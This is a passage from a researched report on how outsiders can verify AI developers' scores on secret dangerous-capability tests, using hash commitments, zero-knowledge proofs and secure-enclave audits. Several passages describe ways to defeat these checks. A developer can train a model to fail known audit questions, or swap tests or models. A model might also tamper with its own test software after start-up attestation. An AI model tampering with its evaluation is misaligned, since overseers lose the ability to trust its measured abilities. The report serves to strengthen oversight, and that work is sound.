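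New York's original law would have worked better in this case than any current state law. It would have required the developer to keep, until March 2035, enough detail to repeat the test. The state could have had an expert examine the questions and, if the model still existed, rerun them and count the refusals.

### The document and the data behind it

The three state laws require developers to keep the redacted parts of documents, and Illinois also requires them to keep an auditor's report. None of the three requires them to keep the test data and transcripts. The EU Code requires a description and a few samples. All four allow a developer to keep everything, and a careful one would, if only to use the same test on its next model.

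The withheld data could decide a court case. A developer accused of making a misleading claim could say it acted in good faith, and the dated records of when it set the threshold would be the best evidence for or against that. The developer could also argue that the claim was not about catastrophic risk, because the state laws exclude information that is already public in a similar form. The state would need to see the test questions to check whether the answers were already public, for example in a textbook.

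A reasonable argument against a long retention rule is that transcripts of a dangerous-biology test may contain correct answers to dangerous questions, and the longer a company stores them, the more chances a thief has to steal them. But the state laws already require developers to store redacted passages for five years, including those redacted for public safety. A rule for test data could let a developer deposit an encrypted copy with a government institute and delete its own. It could also exempt the most hazardous answers if an independent expert had first examined them and signed a statement about the grading.

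Even under a strict retention rule, a regulator in 2033 would get the file from the company it is investigating. The state laws do not require the developer to publish anything in 2028 that would show whether the file had changed since. A cryptographic commitment to the file, printed in the original system card, would show this without revealing any of the questions.

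## Hashes and proofs for tests that stay secret

A cryptographic commitment to a test file relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash, typically 32 or 64 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing the file and checking whether the hashes match.

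Test data is often easy to guess. Suppose the 48-question test were multiple-choice, with options A to D, and the developer published the hash of each correct answer. Anyone could recover the entire answer key by hashing the four letters and matching the results against the list.

The developer can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random value that it keeps secret, to each answer before hashing it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, gives the usual formula:

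*c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*)

Here *m* is the message, *r* is the salt, and ‖ denotes concatenation. With a 32-byte salt, someone who wants to test the guess "C" must also guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Each answer needs its own salt. If all the answers shared one, the developer would give away the whole answer key by revealing the salt for one answer.

The value *c* is a commitment. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a commitment to a locked box that the owner hands over and later opens with a key. A commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning the owner cannot open it to show a different message. A hash without a salt is binding, but it hides only messages that nobody can guess. To open a commitment, the developer supplies the message and the salt, and the reviewer hashes them and compares the result with the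 published value.

A commitment's published value is useless if the developer deletes the questions or loses the salt, so a law requiring developers to keep both would still be necessary.

### A hash tree over the 48 questions

With a single commitment to the whole file, the developer has to show a reviewer all 48 questions or none. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the developer publish one value and reveal questions individually.

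The developer hashes each of the 48 questions together with its number, its answer and a salt unique to that question. It adds 16 blank entries to bring the total to 64, then hashes the entries in pairs to get 32 values. It hashes those in pairs to get 16, and continues until one value, the root, is left. The system card needs to include only the root and the number of questions.

If an auditor asks for question 5, the developer supplies the question and six hashes from the tree.

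| The developer supplies | The auditor can then compute the hash covering |
|---|---|
| Question 5, its answer and its salt | Question 5 |
| The hash of question 6 | Questions 5 and 6 |
| The hash covering 7 and 8 | 5 to 8 |
| The hash covering 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 |
| The hash covering 9 to 16 | 1 to 16 |
| The hash covering 17 to 32 | 1 to 32 |
| The hash covering 33 to 64 | 1 to 64, which is the root |

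If the last value matches the root in the system card, question 5 was in the original file in exactly this form. The six hashes take up 192 bytes and reveal nothing about the other 47 questions.

Suppose the developer swapped 6 of the 48 questions after publishing the root and ran the model on the altered test. The auditor picks 10 questions at random from the transcripts of the run and asks the developer to connect each one to the root, which it cannot do for a swapped question. The auditor misses the change only if all 10 come from the 42 original questions. The probability of that is

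C(42, 10)/C(48, 10) = (42 × 41 × … × 33)/(48 × 47 × … × 39) ≈ 0.225

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The auditor therefore finds at least one swapped question with a probability of 1 − 0.225 = 0.775, or about 78%.

Rajore and colleagues use a simpler formula, which raises the share of good questions to the power of the number checked. Here the chance of missing every bad question is 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, so the chance of detection is about 74%. The formula slightly underestimates detection for a short test because it doesn't account for the auditor never picking the same question twice.

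Random checks are much less likely to catch a small change. If the developer swapped only one question, an auditor who opened ten of the 48 would have a 21% chance of finding it, and one question can determine whether the claim holds in this example. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to open 18 questions if six had been swapped and 46 if only one had. For such a short test, an approved reviewer might as well read every question. Sampling is more useful for long tests. If an eighth of a 4,800-question test were wrong, an auditor who opened ten questions would still have a 74% chance of detecting the problem and would see only 0.2% of the test.

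The auditor has to start from the transcripts, because if the auditor asked for question 5 from the committed file, the developer could reveal the original question 5 without mentioning that the model answered a different one. But the developer also supplies the transcripts, so this check assumes that they are genuine.

### Hashmarks and the problem of guessing

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way for anyone to run a test on a sensitive subject without seeing the correct answers. The questions are public, but the answers are published only as hashes. To mark a model's answer, a tester hashes it and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

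The protocol also includes a quality check that lets an organiser confirm that experts agree on the answers without learning them. Several experts write questions and send them to the organiser with hashed answers. The organiser passes each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. It then discards any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ.

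Hashing the answers works only for questions with one exact answer, such as a standard name, because changing one character changes the hash. It would not suit a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where two experts could give the same advice in different words.

The answers also have to be hard to guess. An attacker can try every possible string of characters or go through a list of plausible answers. A language model makes the second method more efficient because it can put the most likely answers first. Even a model that rarely gets the answer right on its first attempt might get it within a hundred.

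Bricman defends against this in two ways. He uses the question itself as the salt, which stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for every question. He also uses a deliberately slow hash function and suggests setting it to take about a minute per hash on one processor core. An attacker with one core could still find the answer to a yes/no question within two minutes. Trying a list of 10,000 candidates would take about a week on one core, or 100 minutes on 100 cores. If a language model ranked the right answer in the top hundred, the attacker could find it on one core in under two hours.

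A secret random salt would stop the guessing, but it would also stop honest testers from marking their own models. Any scheme that lets everyone check answers also lets attackers check their guesses. Publishing only the total number of correct answers would not solve this because, as Bricman points out, an attacker could change one answer at a time and watch the total. He aims to make guessing take so much computation that people who want the knowledge will look for it elsewhere.

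Developers also cannot use Hashmarks when the questions themselves are hazardous. A question can reveal that a certain obstacle exists and that experts consider it worth asking about, which is an attention hazard even if nobody learns the answer. A developer that withholds its questions for this reason would need another way to convince readers that the score is correct while keeping the questions, the answers and the model's weights secret.

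### Proving a score without showing the test

A zero-knowledge proof can do this in principle. It convinces a reader that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. For the 48-question test, the public part would be a commitment to the model, the root of the hash tree and the score of 28. The weights, questions, answers and salts would stay secret. The developer would prove that it has secret inputs for which three things are true:

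1. The weights match the commitment to the model.
2. The questions, answers and salts produce the root.
3. The model, run on the 48 questions, gives the listed answer 28 times.

To make the proof, the developer's software rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications on whole numbers, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form. It then encodes the record of the computation as a polynomial and commits to it. The reader's software checks the polynomial at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and a typical system has more than 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, so a false record has almost no chance of passing.

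South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a system for proving benchmark results, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer runs the model normally, produces a proof for each output, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. It can publish the proofs as a bundle, which lets readers see every output, or combine them in a further proof that shows only the score. A user can later challenge the developer to prove that a new answer came from a model with the same hash, which would reveal whether the developer had tested one snapshot and released another.

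Their main design hides the weights but uses a public test. They also describe an extension for private tests, in which the developer hides the inputs and outputs too and shares only a hash of the dataset. Multiple-choice questions would be easiest because the proof only has to compare letters. If an AI model graded the answers, the developer would also have to prove that the grader ran correctly.

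### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds to make one proof for nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a new proof for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Even for nanoGPT, which is far too small to answer any of the questions, a developer making proofs one after another at that speed would need about 460 days to cover 48 answers of 300 tokens each.

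Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, measured how long proofs for auditors took on a desktop computer. Proofs for their smallest models, which make predictions from tables of data, took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as running the models without a proof. A proof for an image classifier with up to 3.5 million parameters took about 7.8 seconds.

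The result for the image classifier is a poor guide to larger models. The classifier's largest version does 30 times as much arithmetic as its smallest, yet proofs for both took the same time because, as Scaramuzza and colleagues explain, the software padded all the versions to the same size. South and colleagues found that the resources needed for a proof generally rise in line with the amount of arithmetic.

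Specialised systems have since handled much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports running one of them, zkLLM, on Meta's Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system of the same name and describes another, FlashProve, which Anthropic built.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Are the weights hidden? | Reported by |
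|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes | South and colleagues |
| MobileNet-v2 (images) | 0.4 to 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds per image | Yes | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
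| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes | Solberg |

The times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they show only a rough trend, though a steep one. In 2024, South and colleagues considered their system too slow for frontier models. By November 2026, according to Solberg, who was describing a competitor's work, a zero-knowledge system could handle a model with 400 billion parameters. That model is older and has public weights.

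By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token after a given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. If each of the 48 questions fitted into 1,024 tokens, the developer would need two batches, which would take about seven and a half minutes. Solberg describes a proof that hides the weights but does not mention hiding the question. Someone would still have to add the steps that connect hidden questions to the root and count the correct answers.

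Sable is not zero-knowledge. Its verifier has access to the prompt, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable could still suit an approved auditor who is allowed to read the questions and is testing a model with public weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

Other methods need less computation but give up some of the protection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to the intermediate values of a run in a hash tree and opening only those along one path through the network. A check takes about 12 milliseconds, but the verifier sees some of the weights. *IMMACULATE* notes that a secure enclave runs at almost normal speed, but everyone has to trust the hardware.

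If an outside institute owns the test, the institute and the developer can also use secure multi-party computation to calculate the score together by exchanging encrypted data. Rajore and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B. Each question took about 12 seconds and required exchanging 39 gigabytes of data, so 48 questions would take about ten minutes and nearly two terabytes. The most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly, which is hard to justify when the developer's claim is in doubt.

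### What a valid proof can miss

Rajore and colleagues point out that the owner of a private test could show the auditor a good test and then run a poor one. They discuss an outside organisation that tests other people's models, but the problem is worse if the developer owns both the test and the model. A developer claiming that its model lacks an ability wants a low score. It could let a reviewer approve 48 fair questions, then run the model on 48 others with wrong answers in the key. The reviewer's statement and the score would both be accurate, but they would concern different tests.

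Rajore and colleagues recommend using the same public commitment for the audit and the run, with a zero-knowledge proof that the run used the committed test. A third-party reviewer can easily support this by identifying the commitment's root in their statement. In the example, "we examined the 48 questions behind this root" would be a much better trace link than "we examined the developer's biology test", because a reader could compare the root in the statement with the root in the proof.

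A model can also pass the committed test and behave differently elsewhere. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that knows the audit questions in advance can choose its training data so that the model does well on those questions and badly on others. One model in the study had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. The proofs were valid, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable.

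They don't claim to have broken the cryptography. The proofs guarantee a result on one fixed set of questions, but auditors want to know how the model does on questions it has not seen. The attacks they describe in most detail use decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, though they also report success with other types of model.

This is a serious problem for withheld tests because a developer that writes its own questions knows them in advance. A dishonest developer could train its model to fail those 48 questions, leave the underlying ability intact, and then give a valid proof that the model scored 28.

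Luck and colleagues conclude that the test data must be independent of the model. In practice, the developer would first publish a commitment to the final model, and an outside body would then supply questions the developer had never seen. If the developer learned a large part of the questions during the test, the outside body could not safely reuse them. Fresh questions are expensive in this field because specialists have to write them, as they did for the Virology Capabilities Test. A method that hides the questions from the developer, such as an enclave or multi-party computation, would let the outside body use the same set for longer.

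Even if the developer is honest, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one released. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they use a rounded version of the model. Solberg found that the rounded Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. On a standard knowledge test, two other rounded models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. That is close enough for most purposes, but on a 48-question test each question is worth 2.1 points. If the score is close to the threshold, the rounded and released models could fall on opposite sides of it.

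The developer could also prove a score for one model and serve another to the public, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. Their proofs apply to a committed file, so they suggest runtime checks, for example with secure hardware, to confirm that the same file is in use.

The hardest problem is showing that the score means anything. South and colleagues say that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". A proof that a model answered 28 of 48 secret questions correctly is valid whatever the questions are about. A developer can prove some facts about the hidden file, such as the number of questions or their length, but no calculation can establish that a question requires laboratory skill.

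A score on a secret test is more informative when readers can compare it with another score. If a developer uses the same root for two models, readers learn which model did better, even if they don't know what the test measured. They would learn more if a regulator maintained the test and several developers published proofs against the same root.

### Commitments that developers have published

No published hash commitment to a withheld test of dangerous capabilities has been found so far. One may exist unnoticed, since a 64-character hash is easy to miss in a system card of more than 200 pages.

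The closest example is Anthropic's (2026) public ledger of vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software, which contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company was already providing hash commitments when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were unpatched at the time.

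At first, an entry in the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers. Once the disclosure window closes, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and readers can then check the published details against the hash. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with a label, so Anthropic can't quietly drop a finding that turned out to be wrong.

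Developers could use the same format for their tests. It would also deter a developer from committing to five tests and reporting only the most convenient result, because readers would see the other four entries. Creating the hash tree for 48 questions takes a fraction of a second and, with proper salts, reveals nothing hazardous, so computing time and danger probably do not explain why developers have not made such commitments. A more likely reason is that none of the state laws requires them.

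For tests, the ledger would need to date commitments differently. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A test's date matters as much as its hash, because readers want to know whether the developer fixed the questions and the threshold before the run. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, where nobody could backdate them. A simpler option is to send the root to a government institute before the run and print it in the system card at release. The institute could confirm when it received the root, and thousands of readers would have copies of the card.

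## Tests run in secure hardware, from a 2025 prototype to a 2026 Google pilot

Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow for the largest models. A faster way to get a checkable score on a secret test is to run the test in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. However, anyone who relies on the score has to trust the chip's maker.

Enclaves can also protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. When an outside body wants to run its own test on a proprietary model, it usually sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, but few will. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy for both sides, and that current methods protect the evaluator's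 secrets poorly. With an enclave, the developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and neither can see the other's data.

### How an enclave works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

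Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. If the cloud company that owns the machine inspected the memory, it would find only encrypted data.

The chip also signs a hash of the software in the enclave. Outsiders can use this signature, called a hardware attestation, to find out what is running. It is not enough by itself, because the software could be badly designed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator who can log in remotely could change the program after the chip has signed the hash. Enclave software therefore disables remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and limits what programs can send out.

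An outsider who wants to rely on an attestation needs three things:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes.
2. **Reproducible builds.** The source code is public, and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Without this, an outsider knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.
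3. **Verification.** The outsider checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and looks for a random number that it supplied itself, which proves that the report is new. If everything matches, it encrypts its data with a key from the report, so that only this enclave can read it.

Before sending any questions, an institute that owned the 48-question test would either compile the testing software itself or rely on someone else who had done so. If the enclave reported a different hash from the compiled software's, the institute would not send its questions.

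The lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, are closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because the manufacturer's key signs the attestation anyway. They add that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one victim.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined these parts into a procedure for testing a secret model on secret data and publishing a result that others can check. They are computer scientists at Cambridge, and published the design in June 2025. The auditor shows the test to a regulator but not to the developer. The audit then goes as follows:

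1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the testing code and the questions.
2. If the model is too large, the developer loads it into a separate enclave, which makes a compressed version and signs the hashes of both versions.
3. A fresh enclave starts, creates an encryption key, and publishes an attestation that covers the key and the enclave's software.
4. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts the model and sends it in.
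5. The auditor does the same with the testing code and the questions.
6. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the record of what ran.
7. The enclave publishes the result and a final attestation in a public log, and shuts down.

For the 48-question test, the log entry might look like this.

| Field | What the public sees | What stays secret |
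|---|---|---|
| Enclave software | A hash, and the source code behind it | Nothing |
| Model | A hash | The weights |
| Testing code and data | A hash | The questions, the answer key and the grading code |
| Result | 28 of 48 correct, no refusals | The transcripts |
| Signature | The chip's signature over all the fields above | The chip's private key |

A system card could cite this entry, and a reader could check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The entry provides the two lowest links of the evidence chain, from the score to a test run and from the run to a fixed set of test data. The hash of the testing code and data also works as a commitment, as long as nobody can guess the contents.

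In Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode, the chip signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. Someone could take a genuine signature from a run that scored 35 and publish it with a score of 28. The paper's text describes the attestation as covering the result, so the omission is probably a mistake, but anyone who builds the system from the pseudocode would need to add the result to the signed fields.

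In this design, only a single aggregated result leaves the enclave, and shutting the enclave down destroys everything else, including the transcripts. If the testing code reports only the number of correct answers, nobody can later find out whether the other responses were refusals. The auditor therefore has to decide before the run which counts to publish. The auditor could also have the enclave encrypt a copy of the transcripts for the regulator, which would keep the evidence available for a later dispute.

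The protocol also covers ordinary use. The developer runs the model for its customers in an enclave too, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. With each answer, the customer receives a signed record tying the answer to the audited model and its score. Customers could then check that the model they are using is the one that was tested, but the developer would have to move its whole service into enclaves, a much larger commitment than logging a single test.

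### The prototype and its price

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors rather than a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta, and compressed its weights to four bits each to fit the available memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summaries of news articles and ToxicChat for toxic replies.

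| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

In their introduction and conclusion, they give the cost of the enclave as 21.7 times that of a GPU. Their own prices don't support this:

5.80/0.12 ≈ 48, whereas 2.61/0.12 ≈ 21.7

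So the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and the 21.7 figure is for a processor without an enclave. The paper's discussion of trade-offs does apply that figure to processors without enclaves. Most of the extra cost came from having no GPU. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same four cores without it, but it cost 2.2 times as much because Amazon's system needs a larger machine to host it.

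For a short test, even a 48-fold difference in cost hardly matters. If the model wrote 300 tokens for each of 48 questions, the enclave would take about two hours and ten minutes and cost 84 cents, while the GPU would take 71 seconds and cost less than two cents. Model size is a more serious limit, because a frontier model would not fit in the enclave.

Compressing a model to fit in the enclave weakens claims that the full model lacks an ability, because the attestation from step 2 proves that the small version came from the large one, but not that it is equally capable. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU. On a 48-question test, that 7.5-point difference would be three or four questions, and it favours a developer that wants a low score. The true loss may be smaller, because the enclave score rises to 57.4% when answers that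 the software couldn't read are excluded, and the paper does not make clear whether the GPU score includes such answers.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined had already tried a GPU enclave in 2024. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for joint computations on data that its owners don't share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the staff used the public model GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and had an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

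The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. None of them had a real secret to protect, and the researcher running the test could see the model's full architecture.

Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, and the participants described it in a joint technical report. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying claims about AI, ran the first using prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never run on any model. These prompts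 covered subjects such as chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran the second using its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Going by these descriptions, both tests measured whether the model would produce harmful content, not how much it knew, so they bear more on claims about safeguards than on claims that a model can't help with laboratory work. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) is also concerned with secrecy mainly as a way to prevent contamination, rather than to contain hazardous information. But the same set-up would suit hazardous questions, and the paper mentions cybersecurity tests and government evaluators as likely uses.

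### How each side hides its code

Developers and evaluators may need to keep their code secret, as well as the model weights and test questions. A developer's code for running the model may reveal the model's design, and an evaluator's code may reveal its grading method. But each side also needs to know that the other's code won't leak its data.

Trask and colleagues address this by limiting what hidden code can do. A language model is a long series of simple operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, and public software libraries contain functions for these. The developer can black out the code that shows the order in which it uses those functions. A program then checks that the blacked-out code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

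If the evaluator needs to write code for a model it can't see, the developer can supply a mock version with the same interface. Each side then reviews the other's partly redacted code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. They also agree in advance who gets the result. One side has to rent the machine, but the only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.

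The pilot fell short of this design in several ways, which the paper openly lists.

| Part | Design | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's code | The evaluator can read it, and any hidden parts use only approved functions | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash | The source is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but they can't reproduce the individual builds |
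| Attestation | Each side verifies it independently | The parties relied on Google's services to sign and verify it |

Rewriting the model's code to use only public functions would have been too much work for this project. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

An approved list can stop hidden code from leaking the prompts, but it can't show that the code is running the right model, because a more cautious or older model uses the same additions and multiplications. To rule out a switch, the enclave would have to hash the weights and include the hash in the attestation, as in Attestable Audits, and Google would have to show that its public service used weights with the same hash. The paper on Google's pilot does not report a hash of the weights.

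The paper also doesn't report the results. It gives the model, the sources of the prompts, the type of machine and the software, but not the number of prompts or the score on either test. It therefore provides almost no evidence about Gemini's safety, but much better evidence that a company will load a proprietary model into an enclave with someone else's secret test, which nobody had shown in 2024.

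### The cost of running a model in an enclave

Trask and colleagues give the loss of speed as under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the pilot. Other measurements on the same GPU are mostly higher. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8%, which shrank when the GPU did more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a loss of 11.5% to 20.2% with many simultaneous requests, on the same combination of GPU and processor protection as the pilot.

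Measurements of the performance loss still vary on newer chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1% to 3% on a B200 with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Phala, which sells confidential computing, reports 13% to 22% for one common type of model on a B300 and up to 25% for another. The GPU calculates at full speed in an enclave. The delays come from encrypting the data that passes between it and the rest of the machine, so they depend heavily on how the software sends work to the GPU.

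The 5% figure is therefore optimistic, but this matters little for testing, because a 40% loss would stretch a ten-minute test to about 17 minutes. Such a loss would matter far more to a developer that wanted to serve all its customers from enclaves.

### What the pilot would add to a system card

If Google had printed a score from the pilot in a system card, readers would have known that an outside body supplied the prompts and graded the answers, and that Google was very unlikely to have trained the model on those prompts. Such a score would be stronger evidence than one from the developer's own secret test, where readers have only the developer's word for the questions and the grading.

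They would also have to trust several companies. Intel and NVIDIA made the protected hardware, and a leak of their signing keys would make attestations worthless. Schnabl and colleagues cite researchers who found ways to attack enclaves using side channels (clues such as patterns in the encrypted data), malicious interrupts, and memory modules that misreported their size. A verifier can reject software with a known flaw but can't check for flaws that nobody has reported.

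The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to cheat. This argument is weaker when the developer is also the cloud company. In the pilot, Google supplied the model, the cloud, part of the unreviewed code and the service that verified the attestation. Nothing suggests that it misused this position, and reading some prompts would have put its reputation at risk. But enclaves are supposed to make it unnecessary to judge the developer's motives. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned the cloud.

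The same separation would be possible with a proprietary model if Google ran the test on a competitor's cloud, though it might hesitate to send its weights there. A second option is to keep the machine and change who verifies it. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype with separately verifiable roots of trust and tamper-proof logs of the software. It runs on the same type of GPU and Intel protection as the pilot. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. However, every additional machine holds a copy of the secrets, and breaking one machine would be enough to leak them.

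An enclave is no better than a zero-knowledge proof at detecting a bad test, such as one whose questions the model could answer from a textbook. In Attestable Audits, the regulator examines the test beforehand, so someone other than its author has judged it. For AILuminate, MLCommons working groups that included people from AVERI defined each hazard. Suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements, and few working group members saw those prompts. A biologist who had read a test's questions could also sign a statement that includes their hash, and readers could match that hash to the log entry.

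### Agents, human graders and larger models

In an agentic test, the model may have to run programs, attack a simulated network or search the web, but an enclave is designed to let almost nothing out. The evaluator could put the whole simulated network inside the enclave and include it in the hash. Web access is harder to provide, because a search query could reveal what the test is about. Using a stored collection of pages would avoid this leak but make the test less realistic.

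Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could stop an advanced model from tampering with its own test, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. The measurements they describe would not be enough, since they happen while the software is loading. NVIDIA also describes attestation as typically a one-time check at start-up. If a model altered its testing software an hour into a run, the original attestation report would still look correct. The system would have to repeat the measurements throughout the run or make the software impossible to change.

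Elicitation would also take longer. A tester may change the tools and surrounding software dozens of times. Participants in the 2024 trial took almost 27 minutes to agree on and approve one simple computation. At that rate, 50 new versions of the code would require more than 22 hours of meetings. The parties could avoid this delay for new prompts by treating them as data, but a new tool is code that the developer would want to read.

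In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. An attestation can cover how the model produced those answers, but not whether the staff graded them well. Open-ended biology questions would need graders too. To link the marks to the answers, the enclave could sign a hash of the answers as they leave, and the graders could cite this hash in a signed statement with their marks. A second expert could later regrade a sample of the same answers. An AI grader could work inside the enclave, with the grader's hash recorded in the log, but it might favour models from its own family.

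The pilot's most obvious limit was the size of the model. Flash Lite ran on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, but now they can. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in a protected machine with eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software.

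Besides collecting answers to questions, Pour Demain's test software copied out the model's internal activity as it ran, which could help an auditor find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers rarely give outsiders this kind of access because it usually exposes the weights. The protection made GLM-5.1 about 7% slower in normal operation and 33% slower with the monitoring software, mainly because that software made the processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time.

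The largest models need several machines, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of machines as their next step. The machines would have to encrypt the traffic between them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that even then, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model.
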